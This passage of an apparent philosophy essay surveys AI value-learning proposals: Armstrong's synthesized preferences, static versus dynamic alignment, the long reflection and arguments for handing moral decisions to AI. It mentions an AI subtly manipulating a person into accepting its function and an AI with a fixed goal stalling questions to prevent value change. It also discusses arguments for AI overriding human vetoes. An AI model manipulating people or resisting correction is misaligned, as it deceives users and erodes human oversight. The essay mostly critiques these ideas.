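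*Some Comments* raises doubts about this stage too, because people often describe how to reason about values in ways that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. Armstrong's main protection is that the AI uses all of a person's preferences. If a clumsy combination of views about pain and autonomy seemed to recommend killing everyone, the person's strong preference against that would count heavily against it. This should catch errors the person would recognize at once, but not errors they can't see.

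### Why Armstrong calls the result constructed

Armstrong says he is synthesizing a utility function for a person rather than discovering one. A person's preferences contradict each other and don't cover every case, and what the person comes to prefer can depend on the order they learn things. Anyone who turns these preferences into a complete function has to make choices the person never made. Some moral realists believe there is one correct function to find, but Armstrong points out that none of their theories gives an effective method for finding it. He thinks it would be highly dangerous to build an AI on the assumption that a correct function exists.

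Armstrong aims for an adequate result, since many different results are acceptable. For example, someone might be torn between judging a population by its total welfare and judging it by its average welfare. An AI that gave the two theories equal weight might create a very different future from one that split them 45 to 55. Armstrong argues that the two futures should hardly differ in quality by the person's present standards. If a small change in the procedure led to a disaster, that would be a sign that the whole approach had failed.

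Armstrong also wants the result to stay close to where the person started. In one of his thought experiments, a version of himself wants to become more compassionate and does. The new version wants to be more compassionate still, and so on. Each version approves of the next, but after enough steps he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much, and finally gets rid of humans because they damage mountains. Armstrong's remedy is to keep checking later versions against what compassion meant to the first one.

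He admits to the Future of Life Institute that people would probably reject any set of values a computer assigned them, however good it was. He jokes that "the best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used". As a remedy, he considers letting the person help refine the function. He also wonders whether an AI with a sufficiently safe function should subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't simply let people change the function when they disagree with it, since they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. The reader seems right, because it is hard to see what authority a function built from one week's answers has over someone who has since changed their mind.

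### What the agenda leaves for moral growth

Armstrong expects human values to become much more stable anyway. He thinks that once people can edit their own minds, they will lock in their values to protect themselves from manipulation and to avoid working against their own earlier plans. He also recognizes that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and he asks how an AI could allow for it without letting values change at random.

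He finds a few kinds of growth that are compatible with a fixed utility function. Some moral learning is learning about facts. A person who wants humanity to flourish might become an anarchist on learning that anarchism achieves this, without any change in the underlying value. If an AI gives everyone's preferences roughly equal weight, society may seem to make moral progress even though no individual has changed. People can also bargain over their values, as when a member of one political party moves toward another party's views in return for a similar concession.

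Beyond these cases, he says, it gets trickier. Designers could program a person's values to become gradually less selfish, but Armstrong thinks this feels like a cheat, because everyone would already know where the change was heading. They could instead let values change freely within certain limits. An AI that may have different goals in ten years can't commit everything to its present ones, so real freedom to change makes it somewhat less efficient. Armstrong suggests that people would accept this loss for a process they prefer. He thinks designers would have to build it in deliberately, and he told the Future of Life Institute that "there is a large hole in there".

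He uses present preferences because future ones could be almost anything. He says that with enough pressure, one future Stuart is a Nazi, and that others are saints. He would accept averaging his present preferences with his "reasonable" future ones if somebody could define "reasonable", and that definition would have to come at least partly from what he values now. So he does not rule out moral growth, but he wants today's standards to have some control over it.

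He is also open to letting an AI learn about a person as their views change over a long time, as long as someone has properly defined what it would mean for the AI to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives one such definition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the AI can find out what its goal is but can't affect what the goal turns out to be. According to the paper, this takes a lot of rigorous work in advance. If the AI is supposed to learn by asking a parent, somebody has to define both "asking" and "parent". Asking people again as they change makes this harder, because an AI that helps someone with their daily life will probably affect who they become.

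In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, a short 2019 post, Armstrong comes closest to recommending that we ask people again as they change. Suppose you want apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but you wrongly believe you will still want apples. If someone asks you today which fruit you will want tomorrow, you will give the wrong answer. He calls this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

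People can also be wrong about their future moral views. A man may sincerely say that nursing his mother would not change what he thinks old people deserve. An AI that asks him again afterwards doesn't need a theory of how nursing her would affect his views. Some future questions are hard even to pose today. Armstrong mentions a country whose dubious elected leader starts to behave like a tyrant. Citizens may have firm views about tyranny and about respecting elections, but no preference about this case until they face it. A single round of questions also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet, and societies change partly because new generations replace old ones.

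### Static and dynamic alignment

Designers can mean two different things when they say that an AI should do what people want. Static alignment gives the AI the goals people have when developers train it. Dynamic alignment gives it the goal of serving whatever people want at any given time. Someone who orders "the best-selling novel" for a friend's birthday next year could likewise mean the book at the top of the list today or the one at the top when the shop sends the parcel.

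A static goal is sometimes better. If an AI's only job is to warn people away from buried nuclear waste, most people who want to change its goal probably have bad intentions. A dynamic AI also has to keep collecting information about people, which threatens their privacy. But for an AI with broad influence over people's lives, a static goal is a kind of lock-in.

A simple example shows how much the choice matters. An AI does a woman's food shopping and chooses between two suppliers. Option A is cheap and treats its animals badly, so it scores 1 on cheap food and 0 on animal welfare. Option B scores 0.4 on cheap food and 1 on animal welfare. If w is the weight she gives to animal welfare and 1 − w is the weight she gives to cheap food, then:

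score of A = 1 − w

score of B = 0.4 × (1 − w) + w = 0.4 + 0.6w

B scores higher once her weight, w, is above 0.375. It starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.03 a year. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow people's old moral preferences, their new ones or perhaps an average, so the table compares all three. The average covers her last ten yearly answers, or all of them if there are fewer.

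| Year | Her weight w | Ten-year average of w | Frozen target | Yearly asking | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | A | A | A |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.275 | A | A | A |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.29 | A | B | A |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.365 | A | B | A |
| 11 | 0.53 | 0.395 | A | B | B |

With a frozen target, the AI never changes supplier. By year 11 she would score A at 0.47 and B at about 0.72, but the AI still buys from A. If it asks her every year, it switches in year 6, as soon as she would. With the ten-year average, it switches in year 11.

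Rebuilding the utility function every year would not be enough if the AI treated each version as its final goal. In year 5, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.61. An AI with that function would count the coming switch to B as a small loss and would have some reason to prevent it, perhaps by putting off the next question. A dynamic AI avoids this because its goal is to serve whatever she values, and it treats the function as its latest estimate of that. But it may have a reason to make her values easier to satisfy, which is a different and possibly worse problem.

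### What averaging can and can't do

Whether the five-year delay is good depends on why her weight rose. If she had visited a chicken farm and thought about what she saw, the AI spent five years buying food that she had good reason to reject. If somebody had persuaded her with invented stories, the delay gave her five years to find out. The average uses only the numbers, so it treats both cases the same.

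An average does better against influence that wears off. Suppose her weight has been steady at 0.2 for ten years when faked videos push it to 0.5. An AI that asks every year changes supplier the next time it asks. The ten-year average doesn't pass 0.375 until it includes six of the new answers, so if she discovers the fraud within five years, an AI using the average never switches. But if she takes eight years, that AI switches in the sixth year and keeps buying from B for four years after her weight has returned to 0.2, because the average still includes answers she gave while deceived.

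Tomašev and colleagues use a smoother kind of average in their model of personal AI assistants. If the assistant's rate of updating, λ, is 0.2 and each step is a year, the AI in the shopping example also switches in year 11. Old answers lose influence gradually instead of disappearing after ten years, but a lasting change still shifts the average, whatever caused it. Their model also suggests that designers shouldn't be too reassured by satisfied users. People in the model rely on the assistant more when its picture of them is accurate, even if their values have become badly suited to their circumstances, which the researchers call a trust trap.

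Armstrong also thought it might make sense to replace the function for a single moment with an average over a period. He remarked that short periods fit momentary urges too closely, while long ones allow more manipulation or drift. He was comparing the average with a snapshot, which nobody can influence afterwards, so the longer he collects answers before fixing the target, the more outside influence gets in. In the shopping example, a longer average slows manipulation down because the alternative is to rely on the latest answer alone. A running average is safer than that, but more exposed to influence than a snapshot. If designers averaged the woman's first twelve answers and then froze the result, it would be 0.365 and the AI would buy from A forever. With a thirteenth answer it would be 0.38, and the AI would buy from B forever.

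### Who gets to update the AI

People can make everyday choices, such as which eggs to buy, but they may not be able to judge a plan too complicated for any human to follow. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) sketches a way to keep asking them anyway. Developers would regularly retrain an AI of roughly human ability on people's current judgments about ordinary tasks. A much more capable AI would split hard problems into pieces simple enough for the human-level AI to solve and judge, and then combine the results. When people's values changed and developers updated the human-level AI, further training would pass the change on to the more capable one.

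This relies on good pieces adding up to a good whole, which Mai and colleagues call an untested hypothesis. In their example, an AI booking a restaurant for a group can ask each guest for their preferences and make a reservation, and it does both well. But if it reserves a table at every restaurant anyone likes before looking for one that suits everybody, it makes bookings the group doesn't need. Moral growth could cause a similar problem. Someone who comes to object to factory farming may see nothing wrong with ordering feed, heating a shed or hiring a truck, so an AI that asked only about those tasks would miss the objection.

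*On The Formal Definition of Alignment* proposes a stricter division of labor. The AI would serve a user's current values, "which only the user can update". It would supply accurate facts and sound reasoning, and could explain the best way to achieve what the user wants, but it would never predict or drive a change in their values. If the AI and the user discussed values, each should be about equally likely to change its mind. In the shopping example, the AI could answer the woman's questions about how the hens live, but it could not switch to B in year 4 on the grounds that people like her usually end up preferring it.

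This rule would have helped the woman whose charitable giving stopped because her standing order lapsed. The AI would have kept donating until she told it to stop, so she would at least have had to make a decision. But the AI would also ignore real moral growth until the person reported it. The rule offers little protection from manipulation either, since the man whose online group turned him against his neighbors would gladly update the AI himself. The AI's choice of which facts to mention can also push people in a particular direction, even if the facts are accurate.

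The proposal allows strategic manipulation in rare cases, such as when someone's values are extremely dangerous. A commenter replied that an AI that looks ahead and stops people from endangering each other's freedom already does some of what extrapolated volition involves. The objection is fair, but an AI can predict that a man will hurt his neighbors without predicting what he would believe after a thousand years of thought.

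Asking again also can't undo what an AI has already done. The woman in the example can change her supplier in year 6 and lose little. But if option A had meant clearing a forest for pasture in year 1, her new answer would come five years too late to save the forest.

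## The case for keeping options open while people deliberate

The forest would still be standing if the AI had bought the woman's food and done nothing for her that she couldn't later undo. Some researchers think a powerful AI should always follow a rule like this. It would protect people and preserve their options while they work out what they want, instead of trying to predict the values they will end up with or pursuing their present values on a grand scale.

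Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, wrote in an answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* that the group's work is no substitute for "people deciding how they want to reflect". He says he would be happy with an AI that gives people the time, space and safety to figure out what they want. AI may well become part of people's moral thinking, but he wants people to choose when and how. He doesn't want a company to release a system because its rivals are about to, leaving everyone else to put up with whatever it does to their values. Every proposal he had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation with AI seemed "really bad" to him.

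Under this plan, AI defends people while they grow wiser at their own pace, so human judgment doesn't have to improve as fast as AI does. (The chain of delegates, which Christiano helped devise, turns the same idea into a goal for an AI.) Christiano isn't very confident that people would use the time well.

### Between one answer and the next

Re-elicitation allows an AI to act on people's latest answers, at any scale, until it gets new ones. An AI that preserves options would take large actions in the meantime only if people could reverse them.

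In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this kind of caution can be worthwhile even when people probably won't change their minds. Suppose a town can clear a forest now or decide in ten years. Clearing it is worth 1 over the first ten years and 10 after that. The townspeople see no value in the forest itself now, but there is a 5 percent chance they will value it at 50 in ten years.

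clear now = 1 + 10 = 11

keep forever = 0.05 × 50 = 2.5

wait, then choose = 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 10 = 12

On average the forest is worth much less than the cleared land, but waiting is still better than both alternatives because the town can act on what it learns. This calculation assumes that the later valuation is the better one. If propaganda produced that valuation, the town has gained nothing by waiting.

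An AI that asks people again could also do this calculation if it were uncertain how their values would change, so the two approaches are more alike than they seem. But the result depends on the 5 percent figure, and people are probably bad at estimating the chance that their own moral views are wrong. At 2 percent, the AI would clear the forest. A rule against irreversible steps doesn't require that estimate, though it would also preserve many forests that nobody ever comes to value.

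Even a rule of keeping options open needs some theory of what people value, because keeping one option open often closes another. If a town leaves a forest alone, it may have nowhere to build a hospital, and some patients could die as a result. An AI following the rule has to know which options matter. A rough idea may be enough, since nearly everyone wants to stay alive and free whatever else they want, but designers would still need a source for that idea.

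### The long reflection

The long reflection applies the same policy to humanity as a whole. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made it the middle stage of a three-stage plan in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reach what he calls existential security, where the risk of a catastrophe it could never recover from is low and stays low. It would then reflect, and after that work to achieve its potential. As *What is existential security* explains, even a very low risk makes catastrophe practically certain if it stays at the same level for long enough. With a risk of one in a thousand per year, the chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection would be about one in 22,000.

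The aim is a final answer about which future would be best. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post that quotes Ord's main passages, shows that he allows for several outcomes. If there are moral truths, people would try to find them. If there aren't, they would look for the answer they would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If that fails too, they would look for the best compromise between the remaining views, perhaps by dividing up the galaxies. Ord's second outcome is close to extrapolated volition, except that real people would look for it.

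Estimates of how long this should take differ enormously. The economist Robin Hanson collected several in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). Ord suggests centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggest perhaps tens of thousands of years, and William MacAskill, a philosopher who promoted the idea with Ord, once suggested perhaps a million. MacAskill reasons that humanity may last for billions of years, so a delay of 10,000 years is like a young person taking a few minutes to choose a career.

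Ord estimates that each year of delay makes about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies inaccessible. We would therefore lose two millionths of them by waiting 10,000 years, and one five-thousandth by waiting a million years. Waiting is well worth that loss if the main thing at stake is how much of the universe humanity eventually settles. The estimate doesn't include what the people alive during the wait might lose.

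Ord expects people to keep pursuing knowledge, prosperity and justice during the long reflection, and he thinks many would take only a passing interest in it. He compares it to the Renaissance. *Reading List Preview* calls this comparison worrying, because most people who lived through the Renaissance had no part in it. After centuries of study, participants in a long reflection might decide that anyone who still disagreed hadn't thought hard enough, and lose sympathy for them.

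MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* gives more detail, and *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes much of it. He wants many different cultures to exist side by side, with fairly free migration between them, because people's decisions to move are some evidence of which societies are better to live in. He thinks no culture should become strong enough to conquer the rest, and that lying and brainwashing should be off limits, above all for people in power. He would also have people wait many centuries before settling other stars.

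AI would have a limited role in helping people deliberate. In 2018 MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell advanced AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, even though he is sympathetic to moral realism. He preferred that AI systems offer arguments, and perhaps new experiences relevant to moral questions, while people make the judgments or hand them over very gradually.

### MacAskill's later view

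MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one proposal among others. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research group where he works, he uses "viatopia" for any state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Lost adventurers can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up. Similarly, a society can benefit from scientific knowledge, material abundance and the ability to avoid war before it knows what it wants them for. MacAskill adds that a society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time.

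MacAskill contrasts keeping options open with two other attitudes. Utopians pick an ideal society and aim for it, and their descendants are usually appalled by the choice. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time. Re-elicitation partly resembles this second approach, since the AI does what people want this year and then asks again. MacAskill objects that the second approach gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together, and that it may encourage people to take short-term gains that harm the distant future.

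He also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures, which is in tension with the rest of his list. Some stability is necessary, or the first successful coup would end viatopia. But that stability would make the rules for debate and decision-making the hardest thing in society to change, and the people who write them today may have moral blind spots too.

MacAskill has also given reasons to doubt that reflection would end in agreement. His 2025 Forethought series, *Better Futures*, argues against expecting most people to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. According to Brobin's (2026) *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the series also argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. If both claims are right, Ord's last resort of compromise becomes the likely outcome, and it matters a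 great deal who has bargaining power when the reflection ends.

People may not get a calm period in which to start deliberating. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Reaching safety may also require some of those decisions. Critics cited in *Long reflection* point out that almost eliminating existential risk would probably mean settling questions about global government, human enhancement and space, which are the questions people were supposed to postpone. In that case, reaching safety conflicts with keeping options open, so it is misleading to describe them as successive stages.

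### Who would enforce the wait

Hanson thinks the long reflection would require an oppressive amount of control. People's small choices influence each other, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are too expensive to reverse. For example, no one decided that whole cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding them now would cost a huge amount. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson says it would deserve the name "world government".

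He also doubts that it would ever end. People who grew up in a static world of moral discussion might come to see that world as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, creating the kind of lock-in it was meant to prevent.

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* offers the reply that people could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible in principle. But with unlimited effort and resources, people could in principle reverse almost anything short of extinction, so somebody would have to decide how much effort and expense is too much. A short list of forbidden acts seems more workable. It might ban settling other stars and giving any government or AI permanent control over everyone else, while allowing ordinary cultural change. This would answer much of Hanson's objection, though probably not all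 of it.

Even a short list would be hard to enforce against something people badly want. Another participant in that discussion imagines that scientists learn how to stop aging. An ageless society might be very difficult to reverse, but it is hard to picture governments paying for Alzheimer's research while forbidding anyone to live past 120 for the next thousand years.

Ord is pessimistic about holding technology back, at least today. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), he says that if one country waits, others may run ahead and create similar risks. Instead of trying to slow progress, he would rather improve humanity's wisdom, partly through international institutions that help countries act in their common interest. This is sensible advice for the present, but a long reflection would eventually need such institutions to hold technology back, which he now considers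 extremely difficult.

Christiano's version looks less centralized, because each person could have an AI that protects them. But someone asked him about people who want to hurt others to get ahead and would resist any attempt to change that. If they also have powerful AI systems, protecting one person's options means restricting another's, and unless some authority decides what to restrict, the strongest will decide.

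Waiting might also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world lose out in war and commerce. Without that pressure, ideas could spread mainly because they are fun to believe or because their followers shame anyone who disagrees. And if the economy stops growing, people can gain only at each other's expense, so they learn to use moral arguments to claim a bigger share. The essay admits that MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out economic growth, so this criticism applies to the strictest versions of the long reflection. It also objects to the limits on countries' populations that MacAskill considers as a way to stop any country becoming dominant. Those limits would block migration to the most attractive countries, where people's wish to move would reveal the most.

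A commenter on the essay adds that people often become dedicated altruists because the state of the world makes them desperate. During a long reflection, the worst problems would already be under control. The man who changed his mind about old people while nursing his mother might never do so in a world where machines nursed her.

### What counts as reflection

Some skeptics think "reflection" is a pleasant word with no shared meaning. They accept that learning facts helps people get what they want, and that comparing two outcomes in detail helps them choose. But they find it much less clear what reflecting on whether happiness really matters would involve, or how anyone would know they had done it properly. Like Carlsmith, they see no neutral way to choose between procedures for reflection.

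People disagree about what counts as good reasoning as well as about values. *Reading List Preview* contrasts two views, that all the evidence has to fit together and that one overriding intuition or experience can outweigh the rest. A society that required everyone to reason according to the first view would already have decided against some religious believers.

This difficulty is worse for computed extrapolation, because its designers must choose a procedure before they run it. People who are deliberating can argue about how to deliberate as they go. But whoever protects them still has to know what to protect. If parents in one community keep their children from ever hearing an opposing view, the authorities are not neutral whether they intervene or leave them alone.

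Others object that an AI able to protect reflection properly wouldn't need to wait for it. To keep out harmful influences without also keeping out good ones, the AI would have to understand moral development very well. It could then take shortcuts and calculate most of the answer. Suppose a woman complains that she has less say in the debate only because she hates posting on social media. If the AI doesn't correct for this, the people who post the most may decide the future. If it corrects for this and every other reasonable complaint, the people in the long reflection are just acting out CEV.

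The dilemma is less severe if people deal with such complaints themselves. A referee can keep a chess match fair without predicting the winner, and the players can agree to change the rules before the next match. Christiano similarly doesn't expect AI to recognize every subtle manipulation, so he would have people decide beforehand which influences they want to be open to. He accepts that this may be hard, because people's moral views develop through social life, where others compete to persuade them, possibly with AI's help.

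Still, the objection has some force. An AI that could referee people's deliberation well could probably predict at least part of the outcome. Anyone who wants real people to deliberate anyway needs a reason that holds even if the prediction is good.

### Actual and imagined agreement

Political philosophers have looked for such a reason since John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Rawls argued that principles of justice are fair if people would agree to them without knowing their own class, talents or religion. Nobody has ever been in that position, so the agreement is imaginary.

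Ronald Dworkin argued that an imaginary contract doesn't bind anyone. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A would-be buyer can't go to court on Wednesday and demand the painting for $100 on the grounds that the man would have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin thought imaginary agreements could still be useful in argument. In his example, two poker players notice that a card is missing from the deck. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is winning. The first can fairly say that the other would have agreed before the game to abandon any hand played with a missing card. This imaginary agreement doesn't bind the winning player, but it is a way to point out that abandoning the hand is obviously reasonable. The first player could also say that without mentioning an agreement.

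If Dworkin is right, a policy does not gain authority merely because people would want it after long reflection. A correct prediction that they would want it may still be excellent evidence that there are good reasons for the policy. In that case, the AI should give people those reasons and let them decide.

Jürgen Habermas argued that moral norms need real discussion among the people they affect. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could approve of it as a participant in a reasoned discussion. He objected that Rawls's thought experiment lets a philosopher work out the answer alone. Other people can correct mistakes about their interests that the philosopher would never notice. A factory owner who imagines what his workers want, for instance, may think carefully about wages and never realize how much they resent asking permission to use the toilet. Other people can also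 challenge how the philosopher understands his own interests, since everyone describes their needs in terms they learned from a particular culture.

Part of this argument concerns accuracy, and a good enough simulation could answer that part. A superintelligent AI would presumably know about the toilets. The other part is that workers become joint authors of the rule only if they take part in the discussion. A simulation can't replace that, just as a simulated citizens' assembly isn't self-government.

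Rawls replied in 1995 that his thought experiment doesn't belong to a lone expert, since real citizens examine it together and can reject it if its conclusions seem wrong to them. This is a good defense of Rawls, but it supports extrapolated volition only if people can examine the AI's conclusions before it acts on them.

Imagined consent is sometimes good enough. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim who would surely agree if he could, because nobody can ask him and he might die before he wakes up. Once he is awake, the surgeon has to ask, even if she is certain what he will say. By the same reasoning, an AI could rely on predicted wishes to stop an imminent disaster, but it would have a much weaker case for using them to settle humanity's long-term future while people could be asked and had time to think.

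The rich and articulate usually dominate real discussion, and infants, animals and people who aren't yet born can't join in. Habermas's own test refers to what everyone could approve, so it leaves some room for imagination. Somebody has to guess what the absent would say, and an AI might guess better than most people. For those born during a long reflection, guessing would be only temporary, because they could speak for themselves later if nobody had already made the decision for them.

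## The case for handing moral decisions to reflective AI

If an AI is better than most humans at guessing what infants, animals and future people would say, it might also be better at judging how to treat them. Supporters of handoff go further and would let AI make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. On their view, AI systems would think about morality themselves and change their values when they found good reasons to, so neither living people nor simulations of them would need to grow morally.

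*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends this position. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He argues for handoff, and also that any AI with so much power should do careful moral philosophy and act on its conclusions. He points out that a reader could accept either claim without the other. For example, someone who dreads handoff might still prefer a philosophical AI to one that only maximizes profits, if one of them is going to end up in charge.

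### Virtue, intelligence and speed

He begins by arguing that an AI could in principle be far more honest and compassionate than humans, because developers can aim for those virtues directly, whereas evolution shaped human character without regard to morality. He says that if Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. This is rather weak evidence, because a chatbot's kind and sensible answers don't show how it would treat people who could no longer switch it off.

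He also expects future decisions to be too difficult for people. For example, groups competing for the resources of space might waste most of them on the competition, and small groups might acquire weapons that threaten whole civilizations. Some threats might develop faster than any human can respond. But the need for speed is a better reason to delegate emergency responses than to delegate moral decisions. A government can let an AI stop a cyberattack in milliseconds without letting it decide what humanity should do with other galaxies.

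Bentham's Bulldog thinks that getting morality slightly wrong could lose an enormous amount of value. Totalists hold that a population's value depends only on its total welfare, while critical-level theorists hold that an extra happy life improves the world only if it is happy enough. If the way to maximize total welfare is to create vast numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living, a totalist might think the critical-level theorist's ideal world contains only about 1 percent of the possible value, and a critical-level theorist might think the totalist's ideal world is worse than nothing.

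He guesses that a good compromise between moral theories would be worth less than a tenth as much as the ideal world, and that a world nobody deliberately steers would be worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise. Together, these guesses imply that the future he expects without handoff has less than a hundredth of the value of the best one. Much of his argument depends on them. If a free and peaceful world without deliberate steering were worth 90 percent of the ideal, handing over control to gain the other 10 percent would look reckless.

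### Advice that people would ignore

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if a wise AI only advised people and left the decisions to them, they would ignore its most important advice. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and most people would not care if an AI told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered a great deal. He adds that people tend to correct the moral errors they least mind correcting, so the errors left for an AI to point out will be the ones they are most attached to.

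He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But everyone knows Carlsen is trying to win, and the beginner wants the same thing. If Carlsen might secretly be playing for the other side, the veto would be quite valuable.

People who would reject an AI's moral advice because they dislike it would presumably also refuse to give that AI power. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already leave the future to later generations whose values they won't fully share, and that a chief executive may choose a more competent successor despite some disagreements. These comparisons help, but parents usually have years to influence their children. People might also agree to a handoff before learning what the AI would conclude, but then their agreement wouldn't mean much.

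### An AI whose values keep changing

Bentham's Bulldog would rather have AI change society's values in response to arguments than have it enforce today's values, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. He argues that values will drift unless they are locked in, and that if they drift without guidance, the ones that survive will be those that spread most efficiently, whether or not they are any good.

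Before handing over most critical decisions, he would look for six things:

- Alignment: strong evidence that the AI is not secretly scheming, either from its behavior when it could have got away with something or from studying its internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: a real interest in moral truth, a willingness to change its mind, and some moral views that people don't already hold.
- No lock-in: values that stay open to new evidence and argument.
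- Coherence: preferences that are stable unless a good reason changes them, which he says current models lack.
- Intelligence: enough for the decisions in question, and immense superiority to humans before AI takes over most of them.
- Testing: success at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

Alignment and openness to change are hard to combine. A reader on Forethought's site asked why an AI aligned with human values would endorse a morality that contradicted them. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that an aligned AI may disagree with people as long as it does so openly. But tests of its behavior show how it acts on the values it has at the time. If it revises those values thirty years later, the old results may reveal little about what it will do next. It might conclude that it should look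 after its own interests and cooperate only with others powerful enough to be useful. People would therefore have to trust the way it changes its mind, so it matters a great deal whether they can judge its philosophical ability.

### Who could tell that an AI is good at philosophy

Moral answers are harder to verify than mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, because nobody has an answer key for ethics. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60 percent that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models above most undergraduates in philosophy and below doctoral students.

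One of his proposals is to have human philosophers grade AI systems somewhat better than themselves at philosophy, since good philosophy is usually easier to recognize than to produce. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders would judge the quality of the reasoning regardless of whether they agreed with the conclusion, but they would treat a sufficiently wrong answer as a sign of bad reasoning.

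That exception brings back human judgment. Suppose Aristotle, who defended slavery, had been the first grader. He could have recognized a skillful argument, but he might also have treated "no one is a slave by nature" as a sign that something had gone wrong. An AI trained to please him would then have learned to avoid that answer. Without the exception, though, graders could reward brilliant arguments for monstrous conclusions. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, also doubted in a podcast for the organization that having AI systems evaluate their successors would work as well as the plan needs.

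The researcher Carl Shulman suggested a plan that relies less on human moral judgment. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, such as by trusting intuition more or preferring simple theories. They would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers can be checked, and then ask the best performers the moral questions. This seems more promising than the ladder, but it assumes that the ways of reasoning that make a good forecaster also make a good moral judge. As Bentham's Bulldog admits, ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and systems that succeed in other subjects might not have them.

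He would also look for agreement between different AI systems and different methods. That would be real evidence if the systems were independent, but models trained on much the same human writing may share its mistakes. People can probably rely less on the judgment they want to replace, but they still need it to choose the tests and decide what counts as passing.

He falls back on the claim that an AI only somewhat wiser than the best human philosophers would still decide better than people do. This may be true, but he accepts that such an AI would probably miss most of the future's possible value. The argument for handing it control then depends mainly on how badly people would manage without it.

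### Losing the vote

Even a very wise AI would take decisions away from people who never agreed to give them up. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or what role most people's consent would play.

Bentham's Bulldog expects digital minds, meaning conscious AI systems with their own interests, to vastly outnumber humans one day. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of a quadrillion to one, though he warns against taking the figure literally. If such minds deserve political rights, ordinary liberal principles would give them nearly all the votes, and denying them the vote would disenfranchise almost everyone.

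This is a serious argument if digital minds exist and are conscious. But a company that could copy voters could also win elections by copying them. One of his readers raised this problem, and he answered that AI systems under a corporation's control presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that owners could make them virtuous until people trusted them with power, then take control. One of Bentham's Bulldog's safeguards would make this harder. Governments could require AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan, while investigators checked for collusion. People could also wait to create enormous numbers of digital minds until they had decided how those minds should vote.

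He thinks it plausible that democratic participation matters only because it produces good decisions. People already delegate to elected representatives, and nobody expects uninformed voters to choose which cancer treatments scientists develop. But voters can remove their representatives, and patients can refuse treatment. Anyone who agrees with Habermas that people should be joint authors of their rules will want more than good results.

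His most attractive offer is that humans keep the solar system and AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about what happens near Earth, so they would lose little that they currently want. But they would have to trust a much more powerful party to honor the deal, and their descendants might care about the rest of the universe more than they do.

### If there are no moral facts

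A philosophical AI might reach conclusions that people find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will probably become alien anyway, and that people have reason to do what they would want if they were wiser. For example, someone who would refuse a drink if they knew it was poisoned has a reason to refuse it even before they know.

But the person with the drink already wants to live, just as Fred already wants the diamond. If an AI tells people to pursue something none of them has ever cared about, only a moral realist can easily say they should do it anyway.

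In case there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog proposes a parliament of moral theories. Suppose that after ideal reflection 50 percent of people would be totalists, 20 percent would be critical-level theorists, and 30 percent would hold a person-affecting view, on which creating extra happy people is not in itself a reason to act. The AI would decide as if each theory held that share of the seats.

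An AI whose job is to predict what humans would come to think is essentially carrying out extrapolated volition. Its own moral growth no longer has any special authority, and the objections to simulated reflection apply again. Bentham's Bulldog says such predictions would be easier to verify than independent moral truths. That may be true for short "what if" questions, but nobody can check what people would believe after centuries of ideal reflection.

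In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) denies that anyone has a coherent extrapolated volition to predict. He sees each person and each society as a coalition of competing wills, and thinks any permanent settlement between them would create permanent losers who would be right to reject it. A parliament that keeps changing its membership might partly answer his objection. But if the seats depend on what people come to value, that is a good reason to keep asking people what they value.

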